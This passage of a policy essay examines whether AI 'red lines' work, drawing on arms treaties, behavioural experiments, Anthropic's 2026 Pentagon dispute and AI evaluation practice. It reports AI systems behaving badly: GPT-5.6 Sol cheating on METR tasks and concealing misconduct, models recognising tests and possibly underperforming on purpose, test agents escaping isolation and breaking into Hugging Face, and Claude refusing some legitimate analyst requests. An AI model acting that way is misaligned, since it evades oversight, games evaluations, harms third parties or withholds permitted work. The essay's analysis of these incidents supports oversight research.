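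Most AI red lines contain no number, so they are more like the convention than SALT I. But limits on superhuman persuasion or on computing power are closer to the 150-kiloton rule.

Even a prohibition with no numerical limit can lead people to switch to something it allows. The Limited Test Ban was absolute, and underground tests replaced the ones it prohibited. Similarly, under a red line against AI systems that improve themselves without human authorisation, a company could continue the same research and have an employee approve each round. The approvals would help if the danger is that nobody is responsible, just as underground testing reduced fallout, but they may change very little if the danger is that the systems improve faster than anyone can check them.

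The EU's exceptions for police use of live facial recognition resemble the tear-gas exemption because both allow lawful possession of tools that could be put to a banned use.

A treaty could avoid some of this problem by following the convention's definition, which treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in a quantity that fits that purpose. A new nerve agent isn't exempt just because it is on no list. An AI treaty could likewise prohibit AI from taking any part in nuclear launch decisions except for a few named functions, such as filtering radar data. Advisory systems, which a narrower ban would leave legal, would then be illegal until governments agreed to allow them.

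## Whether explicit rules weaken responsibility inside organisations

Even a carefully drafted AI treaty will leave engineers, managers and officers to decide what to do about everything it permits. Critics expect a list of prohibitions to make them worse at this, because they will ask whether a project is on the list instead of whether it is harmful. Economists and psychologists have tested similar worries in experiments, and in several of these a rule did make people behave worse, though the rules were mostly weak and the stakes small.

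### Minimums that people resent

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) had pairs of strangers play a game for money. One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who received double. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum gift or leave the agent free. The experiment tested three different minimums, with about 70 agents for each, and each agent said in advance how much they would give with and without the minimum.

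| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift if the principal left the agent free | Average gift if the principal imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The lowest minimum halved the average gift. It forced the most selfish agents to give a little, but most agents gave less than they would have without a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. The highest minimum barely reduced the average gift, because the selfish agents had to give enough to make up for what others withheld out of resentment.

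This resembles the earlier example of five developers, in which a limit restrained the reckless developers but the careful ones drifted towards it. But Kosfeld and Falk also ran a version in which a minimum of 10 was part of the game, and agents gave more than when the principal had chosen to impose it. A law that applies to every AI developer is closer to that version than to a limit set by a boss who distrusts one employee. Kessler and Leider (2012), in *Norms and Contracting*, likewise found that a minimum both players had agreed to often did not reduce effort.

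Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the game four times with 476 people, using the two lower minimums. They again found that control had a hidden cost, but it was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of having a minimum. When they paid another 228 people a flat fee, so that the points were worth nothing, the hidden cost clearly outweighed the benefit. People therefore seem to overstate their resentment when no money is at stake, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask engineers how they would react to a new rule.

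An agent who gave nothing in these games only kept money that the principal had no claim to. Someone who withholds a gift from a distrustful partner won't necessarily release a dangerous AI model out of resentment at a law.

### A fine that parents treated as a price

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for arriving at least ten minutes late. The fine was less than 1% of the monthly fee and about the price of half an hour of babysitting. The centres dropped it after week 16.

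The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published results for each centre.

| | Before the fine | With the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. The original contract stated the closing time but not the penalty for missing it, so parents may have worried that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as excluding their child. Once the centres introduced the fine, parents had reason to believe it was the worst that could happen. Parents tested this over several weeks by coming late more often, and they had no reason to stop when the centres removed the fine.

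The experiment is useful evidence for critics of red lines. Before any rule exists, a company with a manipulative chatbot may worry about how regulators and the public will react. If a government then bans only superhuman persuasion, the company may conclude that little will happen to it for anything milder. The experiment also suggests that repealing a badly designed rule may not restore the restraint that existed before it.

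But the parents were paying to do what the centre had asked them not to do. Companies are not supposed to be able to pay to cross a red line, although a company might treat the penalty as a price if it were only a fine it could easily afford. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one would have stopped parents coming late. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, which few companies would regard as the price of a service.

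### Business decisions and ethical ones

In *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) used a situation closer to industrial regulation. Participants played managers in an industry whose factories released toxic gas. The firms had agreed to run expensive cleaning equipment for most of the day. Some participants faced no penalty for cheating, while others faced a small chance of inspection and a modest fine.

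In two studies, people cooperated less under the weak penalty than under none. The second study found that people who faced a penalty were more likely to see their choice as a business decision than as an ethical one, which may explain the result. A third study supported the idea that the size of the penalty matters more to people who see the choice as a business decision. A manager who sees it that way compares the likely fine with the cost of running the equipment.

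On this evidence, a weakly enforced prohibition could be worse than no prohibition. That should worry proponents of AI red lines, since most of the absolute prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted had no means of detecting violations. But a strong penalty can work even on people who think only about costs. In a related experiment, investors asked their partners to return part of an investment, and most partners who faced a severe penalty returned the amount requested.

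The day-care and factory studies measured how often people did what the rule penalised, but critics of red lines need evidence about conduct that a rule still allows. Of these experiments, only the gift game provides it, and there the effect depended partly on who had set the minimum.

### Ethics programmes and accounting standards

Unlike the players in these games, an employee of an AI company has colleagues, a manager and a career to consider. *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping* notes that over two decades companies have set up many systems to detect and punish misconduct, but researchers still know little about how well these systems work overall.

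In the best-known survey, *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999), Treviño, Weaver and colleagues asked more than 10,000 employees of six large American companies what they thought their company's ethics programme was for. Where employees thought it promoted shared values, they reported less misconduct and were more willing to raise problems. Results were also better where employees thought it was about obeying rules and detecting violations, but the difference was smaller. The harmful programmes were those that employees thought existed to protect top managers from blame.

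In the survey, programmes built around rules were not associated with worse behaviour, as they should have been if explicit rules made employees stop thinking about ethics. The results suggest that rules do most harm when staff see them as an excuse for their bosses. An AI company could give its staff that impression by answering every internal objection with its list of red lines. But a survey taken at one time can't establish cause. Companies that behave well may find it easier to persuade employees that their ethics programmes are sincere.

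Accounting research offers some support for the critics. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked experienced finance executives to decide how a company should report a lease. Some applied a precise standard, like the American lease rule of 1976, and others applied a less precise one that left more to their judgement. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive option of keeping the debt off the balance sheet.

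An executive with a precise standard can point to a number, but one with only a principle must be ready to defend the decision to an auditor or a judge. However, a vague principle restrains people only if they expect someone competent to challenge them. Auditors and courts have questioned company accounts for generations, while few outsiders can yet question an AI developer's judgement in the same way. A vague duty to build responsible AI might therefore restrain a developer less than a vague accounting standard restrains a finance director.

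### Waldron on wanting to know where the line is

In *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that for some prohibitions, merely asking for a precise limit can be wrong. He was writing about memoranda by American government lawyers on interrogating prisoners. The most notorious, from August 2002, advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure, serious injury or death. It also concluded that many cruel and degrading acts were not severe enough to count as torture.

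Waldron accepts that people often have good reason to want a precise rule. A taxpayer may reasonably want to know exactly how much she can deduct, because there is nothing wrong with paying no more tax than the law requires. But he says "there are some scales one really should not be on", and gives the example of a husband who wants to know how far he can push his wife around before it counts as domestic violence. The husband has no legitimate interest in an exact answer, because he shouldn't be pushing her around at all.

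The argument applies to some AI red lines better than to others. A company that asks how sexual an AI-generated image of a child can be before it becomes illegal is like the husband. A company that develops vaccines with AI is more like the taxpayer. Its researchers need to know which work they may do, because the same knowledge can help cure a disease or spread one. Advertising involves persuasion, so an advertiser could also reasonably ask where superhuman persuasion begins. The harder case is an advertiser who asks because he plans to get as close to that line as possible.

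Waldron thought the ban on torture should stay absolute, partly because it supports the law's wider opposition to brutality. One of his examples is *Rochin v. California* (1952), in which police had a suspect's stomach pumped to recover two capsules of morphine. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because such methods were "too close to the rack and the screw". This is the reverse of the ceiling effect, because the judges used the shared horror of torture to condemn something milder, without having to decide that the police had tortured anyone.

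Whether people use an absolute ban this way depends on how they interpret it. The 2002 memorandum treated everything short of torture as a separate category with weaker protection, while the judges in *Rochin* treated similarity to torture as a reason to object. A government could encourage the second approach to AI by stating why it adopted each red line. For example, if a ban on superhuman persuasion condemned exploiting people's weaknesses, it would be easier to criticise a companion chatbot that exploits loneliness with only ordinary persuasive skill.

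### Why subordinates ask for clear rules

Waldron's suspicion fits someone who wants to do something cruel and asks how much the law will tolerate. But other people want a clear limit because someone more powerful may order them to cross it.

Captain Ian Fishback served with the US Army in Afghanistan and Iraq, where soldiers had abused prisoners. In September 2005 he wrote to Senator John McCain that he had spent 17 months trying to find out what standards applied to the treatment of detainees. His superiors had not given him a clear answer, and he was certain that the confusion had contributed to the abuse. That December, Congress passed a law sponsored by McCain that limited military interrogators to the techniques listed in an army manual and separately banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment.

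Fishback wanted an exact rule so that his soldiers wouldn't mistreat anyone. The law gave him both a list of permitted techniques and a broader prohibition, so a soldier could refuse an unlisted technique without having to show that it was cruel. Interrogators could use only techniques in the manual, so a gap in the manual didn't help anyone who wanted to be brutal. A list of AI prohibitions would not have this advantage, because the list itself wouldn't rule out anything it omitted.

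Clear rules can also strengthen a shared norm. In an experiment on conservation, people who knew of a formal penalty felt guiltier about failing to cooperate and disapproved more of others who failed. This is evidence against the general claim that penalties drive out moral thinking. People may see a choice as purely financial if the penalty looks like a small charge, but as a serious matter if the penalty looks like public condemnation.

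A rule doesn't protect the person who relies on it. An engineer who refuses to work on a prohibited system still needs a law or a union to stop the company from dismissing them.

### What happened to Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 tested many of these ideas. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal judgment, says that Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers. Anthropic kept two red lines in its contracts for the AI model Claude, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

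Much of what remained was serious military work. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, Amodei said the Pentagon's uses included intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

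Anthropic won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but could not respond to a contract dispute by trying to cut the company off from unrelated business.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other law. The majority thought officials had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected the company's free-speech claim. Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against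 AI startup Anthropic* quotes the majority's view that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term "that the Department deemed essential". The dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched the law's wording. After the ruling, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's order still applied to other agencies.

The two limits helped Anthropic refuse, as proponents of red lines expect. But the company lost the contract for refusing, and the more recent judgment allowed the government to treat the refusal as a security risk. A smaller supplier might have given in.

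### Whether the two limits narrowed the debate

Critics could see the terms of the contract as confirming their fear. Anthropic relaxed its general restrictions for the military but kept two. Most of the public argument was about those two, and much less was about whether an AI company should help plan attacks or conduct cyber operations.

PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that supports the Pentagon, says the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic developed a special version, Claude Gov, to handle more national-security work, but kept the two prohibitions. Restraint weakened in areas the company had not explicitly prohibited, much as critics would predict.

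The prohibitions probably did not cause this. The government wanted a model that would do its work, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to supply one whether or not it had any red lines. Some of the refusals may also have been mistakes, since an analyst has to read violent messages to assess a threat. The two prohibitions might have made the looser terms easier for Anthropic's staff to accept, but establishing that would require evidence from inside the company.

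At least one Anthropic employee still asked about conduct that was not on the list. According to BGR, which cites Semafor, the employee asked a senior executive at Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, about its platform's role in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The question offended Pentagon leaders and helped start the dispute. One employee can't represent a whole company, but the question suggests that this one did not regard everything short of a red line as other people's business.

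The argument also spread to Anthropic's competitors. TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation* reports that OpenAI took over some of the work and soon had to change contract wording that would have allowed the uses Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal, writing that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

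Others objected to companies deciding such matters at all. Matthew Guariglia of EFF, the digital-rights group, argued in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Americans' protection from surveillance shouldn't depend on closed negotiations between the military and an AI company. He wanted Congress to pass privacy laws and didn't treat Anthropic's limits as a substitute for them.

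The two limits therefore brought more people into the debate and raised the question of who should decide, but did little to extend the debate to other military uses. Without the limits, the public would probably have heard less about the issue, because a company that accepted "all lawful uses" would have had no reason to quarrel publicly with the Pentagon. The planning of attacks would have received no more attention than it did.

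The limit on weapons is also less absolute than it sounds. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports Anthropic's argument that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely. ARTICLE 19 warned campaigners that this kind of argument can backfire. If Claude became reliable enough, Anthropic would have to decide whether it objects to any AI system choosing whom to kill or only to unreliable ones.

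## What staying below a line shows about safety

Anthropic says today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and it would need tests to find out when that had changed. Developers also rely on tests when they claim that a model stays below a red line. People often confuse three claims that developers make from these tests. Suppose the maker of the companion chatbot tests it under a ban on superhuman persuasion. The company could report that its testers saw no superhuman persuasion, make the stronger claim that the chatbot isn't capable of it, or tell customers that the chatbot is safe.

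If testers find no sign that a chatbot can out-persuade a human expert, they may not have tried hard enough. Even a chatbot that really can't do this might still exploit lonely customers.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model do something forbidden, and it never does. If the model failed 1% of the time and the trials were independent, it would still get through all 300 without a failure about 5% of the time. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this upper bound.

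A rate of 1% sounds low, but people may use a popular chatbot a million times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be zero. They hold only if the trials resemble real use. Testers learn much less from 300 rewordings of one request than from 300 different requests. Random trials also understate the risk from jailbreaks.

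Capability tests can also miss a dangerous skill, because a model may have the skill without displaying it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have such a skill, and a test for it never flags a model that lacks it. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, the other 20 pass along with the 800 harmless ones, so 20 of the 820 models that pass, or 2.4%, are dangerous. If the test catches only half, 100 of the 900 that pass, or 11%, are dangerous.

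A pass lowers the risk from 20% in both cases, but a developer who doesn't know how often the test misses a real skill can't tell whether the remaining risk is 2.4% or 11%. To measure the miss rate, researchers would need to run the test on models they already knew to be dangerous.

Passing a second test that also catches half of the dangerous models would reduce the 11% to about 6%, as long as the two tests' misses were independent. If both tests missed the same models, passing the second would leave the figure at 11%.

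Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm the skill could do. Most people would tolerate a 2.4% chance that a chatbot is pushier than its maker believes, but they would worry much more about the same chance that a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

### Why tests miss capabilities

Testers often get less out of a model than later users will. A model may do much better with more time to reason, better instructions or extra software tools. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a team with only a few weeks for testing may miss methods that users discover over the following years.

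Thoroughly testing what a model can do can itself be dangerous. In its *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it let some models reason for far longer in cyber tests than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. It also turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work. Both are sensible ways to avoid underestimating a model, but in July 2026 models tested under these conditions broke into another company's computers.

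Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reported that it saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment and showing considerable awareness of its situation. A model that can tell a test from real work might behave well only during the test, or perform badly on it on purpose. Raman and colleagues made this kind of deception one of the three case studies in their recommendations on thresholds.

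GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misconduct in fairly obvious ways, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour in tests, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

### Three scores for one model

Results also depend on how testers score them. METR gives models software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled human would need, and estimates a "50% time horizon", the length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden answers, so METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

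| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 would fall below that limit by one method and above it by the other two. METR considered none of the figures robust.

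METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable judgement, but someone who read only that the model was below Critical wouldn't know that METR's own measurement was inconclusive.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know whether a model will do a job properly, but less sense for a regulator who wants to know what the model could do if it ignored the rules. A model that breaks into the answer file of a cybersecurity test has failed the test, but it has also shown some skill at breaking in.

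A company that wants to stay below a threshold may be able to do so without falsifying anything, by choosing between several defensible scores. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, about 118 of whom answered the questions on this subject. The respondents generally agreed that AI companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below risk thresholds. They also pointed to the current limitations of model evaluations.

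The survey is evidence of what experts suspect, but it doesn't identify any company that did this. METR published all three numbers from its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though they were awkward.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models, which it ran as agents in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI, agents reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they were looking for solutions to the test.

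The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) called the breach serious but said its immediate consequences were limited, and warned that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The attack might not have crossed the IDAIS scientists' red line on cyberattacks, which covers only those that cause serious damage.

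One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber skills OpenAI had assessed as High, the level below Critical, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the attack, it called the research model even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI can't have rated that model Critical, because its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, calls a later model, Astra, the first at that level.

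Two watchdog groups disputed this in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). A lawyer at Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the research model had met the criteria for Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought the models had reached that level, and noted that the attack had run independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions.

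The rating mattered because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a High model, but also during development for a Critical one. Neither requirement applied to a High model that the company was only testing internally.

The watchdogs say the model that led an attack on another company had crossed Critical, OpenAI's most serious threshold, which would mean OpenAI failed to notice. OpenAI says the model was below that threshold. In either case, the rating below Critical did not mean that the model was safe to test in this way. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents also did some harm by reproducing part of the break-in and copying private test data into a public dataset.

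### What the tests had and hadn't measured

The day after the attack was disclosed, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already led people to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. The attack therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's tests had missed a hidden skill. The benchmarks and assessments gave less warning that a model would choose to attack. METR had also focused on capabilities in June, because it considered them the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models.

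Heidy Khlaaf, who has criticised companies for choosing their own risk thresholds, objected to calling the models "rogue". In comments quoted by Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she blamed faulty reward functions, the rules by which developers score a model's behaviour in training. She also said that few people understand the limits of isolated test environments. If she is right, better engineering and containment would have done more to prevent the attack than a different capability rating.

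OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mostly supports that view. It says the company did not monitor the models' reasoning during these tests, and estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products made similar attacks over 100 times less likely. These are the company's own findings, made in hindsight.

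There had also been warnings, which the company could have acted on without a capability threshold. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of part of the company's research systems. The tests resumed two days later, after some repairs.

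The attack is good evidence that a model can do harm below a threshold, but not that the threshold made anyone less careful. OpenAI's account shows no sign that the High rating made staff complacent, though critics of red lines could suggest it did. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response didn't grasp the significance of what the agents had been doing.

In August OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI would not have said this if it treated its thresholds as the most it had to do, but it took a public failure to prompt the change.

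Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, in which their models broke into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Whether these breaches also count as harm below a line depends on how Anthropic and Meta had rated the models' cyber skills beforehand. The breaches more clearly show that testing a model can itself be dangerous.

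### How OpenAI words its findings

Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The card covers GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, and states that "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement."

OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 was below the threshold is a claim about what the models can do, but tests could support only the weaker claim that OpenAI had found no evidence that they reached it. METR was more careful about the higher, Critical threshold, writing that it did not "believe" GPT-5.6 Sol met it. OpenAI was also more careful in August, when it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber skills. It treated that uncertainty as a reason to be stricter with Astra, but mentioned none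 in its statement about GPT-5.6.

The card also says that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" of the models' High ratings. OpenAI bases this claim on the safeguards, not on the models being below Critical, so it isn't making the mistake critics fear. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't contradict the claim, because the agents there ran without those safeguards. But the claim covers only cyber, biological and chemical risks, and a customer who overlooks the word "associated" could easily take it as a verdict on the whole product.

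OpenAI handled one later result better. After the attack, it built a test that gave models very difficult problems and a chance to break into nearby systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break in in 56% of tests, while Astra "made no such attempts in these tests". OpenAI added that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions, not normal use.

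How much Astra's zero failures show depends on the number of trials. After 50 clean trials, a failure rate of nearly 6% would still be plausible. OpenAI also based the test on an attack it already knew about, and it warns that future incidents may not resemble that one. The same announcement calls Astra "our most aligned model to date". That claim is much broader than the result of one test, though it also rests on other tests.

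These documents exaggerate when they omit a phrase such as "in our tests" and present a finding as a fact about the model. This is subtler than arguing that a model is safe because it is below a line, which none of them does. All of them come from one company, so they are weak evidence of how other developers word their results.

### How to get better evidence

Proponents of red lines can reply that these problems come from weak evidence and that regulators could demand better. Regulators could require a safety margin, as Raman and colleagues recommend for uncertain measurements. The margin should also allow for improvements after the test. Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and a new model completes 30%. If better tools usually raise scores by a third, users might get the model to 40%, still below the line, but if better tools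 usually double scores, it might reach 60%. The developer would need to know how much earlier models had improved after release.

A safety margin can't make up for a very poor measurement. To be cautious, a regulator could judge GPT-5.6 Sol by the top of METR's range, which is 40 hours by the standard method. But when cheating attempts are left out, the top is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. A threshold with a margin that large would probably stop every new model, including harmless ones.

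Regulators could also ask for a safety case instead of a report that a model passed. The developer would have to explain how harm might happen, give evidence that each route is unlikely, and let a reviewer look for the weakest step. For the July tests, OpenAI would have had to argue that agents couldn't leave the test environment, that staff would notice quickly if they did, and that someone would then stop the test.

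OpenAI says it had tested the environment beforehand, so it had evidence that the agents couldn't get out, but they did. A reviewer could have seen that the main monitoring system wasn't running on these tests, and might have asked who had the authority to stop a test. Finding those gaps wouldn't have required predicting how the agents would escape.

A safety case still depends on someone thinking of the right dangers. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers can usually specify how a nuclear or aerospace system might fail, but not how a general-purpose AI might. OpenAI said it had not expected separate test runs to coordinate with each other, so its safety case might well have left that out. Proof in advance that a model can't cross a red line would have the same weakness.

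Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to underestimate risk. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards and let it read the model's reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

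After the attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, the decision to let the test continue and the slow response afterwards. A regulator that wanted to know why nobody stopped the agents would need to set the investigation's scope itself.

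METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes broader reviews. Outsiders would examine a developer's internal incidents and judge whether training might be hiding worse behaviour. They would also assess whether the developer's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing. These reviews would have been useful before July even if every model was below Critical, because they cover how a developer controls its models as well as what the models can do.

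Outside testing also has risks. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reports that setup mistakes at Irregular, an outside testing firm, may explain how models escaped during tests. OpenAI has since said it will recommend security controls to the outsiders who run its riskier evaluations.

A regulator could improve safety labels at little expense by requiring companies to publish the conditions of a test along with the result. The companion chatbot's maker would have to disclose how many conversations it had tested, what instructions and tools the chatbot had, how testers scored the conversations, and whether the company could block the evaluator's report. Customers would read that the chatbot had not out-persuaded a human expert in 300 conversations, that a failure rate of 1% was still plausible, and that nobody had measured what happened to people who talked to it every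 day for a year, instead of reading only that it had passed.

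## Harms that build up without any single prohibited act

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every day for a year may end up lonelier and poorer, even if no single conversation did much harm. A regulator would struggle to prohibit diffuse harm like this, however good the tests were, because a red line has to forbid a particular use or behaviour, and each message is harmless enough to allow.

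### Fifteen products at 4%

Suppose a government worries that AI is taking over decisions about small-business loans, and bans any product that makes more than 5% of them. Fifteen companies then each sell a product that makes 4% of the decisions. Together the products account for 60%, and every company has obeyed the law. Lowering the limit to 2% wouldn't help, because thirty products at 2% each would reach the same total. A limit on each product can't control the total unless something also limits the number of products.

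Withdrawing any one product would reduce the total only from 60% to 56%, so each company can truthfully say that its product makes little difference. If the change takes ten years, AI's share rises by six percentage points a year, and no single year's increase looks like an emergency.

Examining any one product may also not reveal the damage. When AI makes 4% of loan decisions, a bakery wrongly rejected by one product can find a human loan officer at another bank. When AI makes 60% of them, the bakery may get the same wrong answer almost everywhere if most of the products run on the same model. By then, the banks may employ few people who know how to judge a loan.

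Competition law wouldn't catch this either. American merger regulators measure market concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Under their 2023 guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800, and the fifteen products would contribute only 240.

### How small changes could end in catastrophe

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. They say economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and shop, but also because both depend on people's work. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would lose much less by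 neglecting people.

Competition would drive the change, because a company that kept humans in charge might lose business to one that didn't. Remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would keep their spending power but depend on a state that no longer needed them. Economic growth might look excellent throughout, and every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. It is hard to find a step in this process that a treaty could prohibit.

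In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. A "decisive" risk is an abrupt disaster, typically caused by a superintelligent AI system. An "accumulative" risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

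In her scenario, set in 2040, people have lived for years with AI-generated disinformation, constant surveillance, mass unemployment and insecure household devices. A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people who no longer trust what they hear fail to cooperate. A red line on cyberattacks would cover the attack but not most of what made it so hard to survive. It would still help by removing one possible trigger, although another shock might have the same effect.

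Structural risk is an older and broader idea, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Technology can create danger by changing the situation people face, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. For example, if AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles, leaders on both sides might fear losing theirs and feel pressure to fire first. A ban on giving AI the authority to launch weapons wouldn't apply, because no AI system in this example has that authority.

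### Whether people would notice and resist

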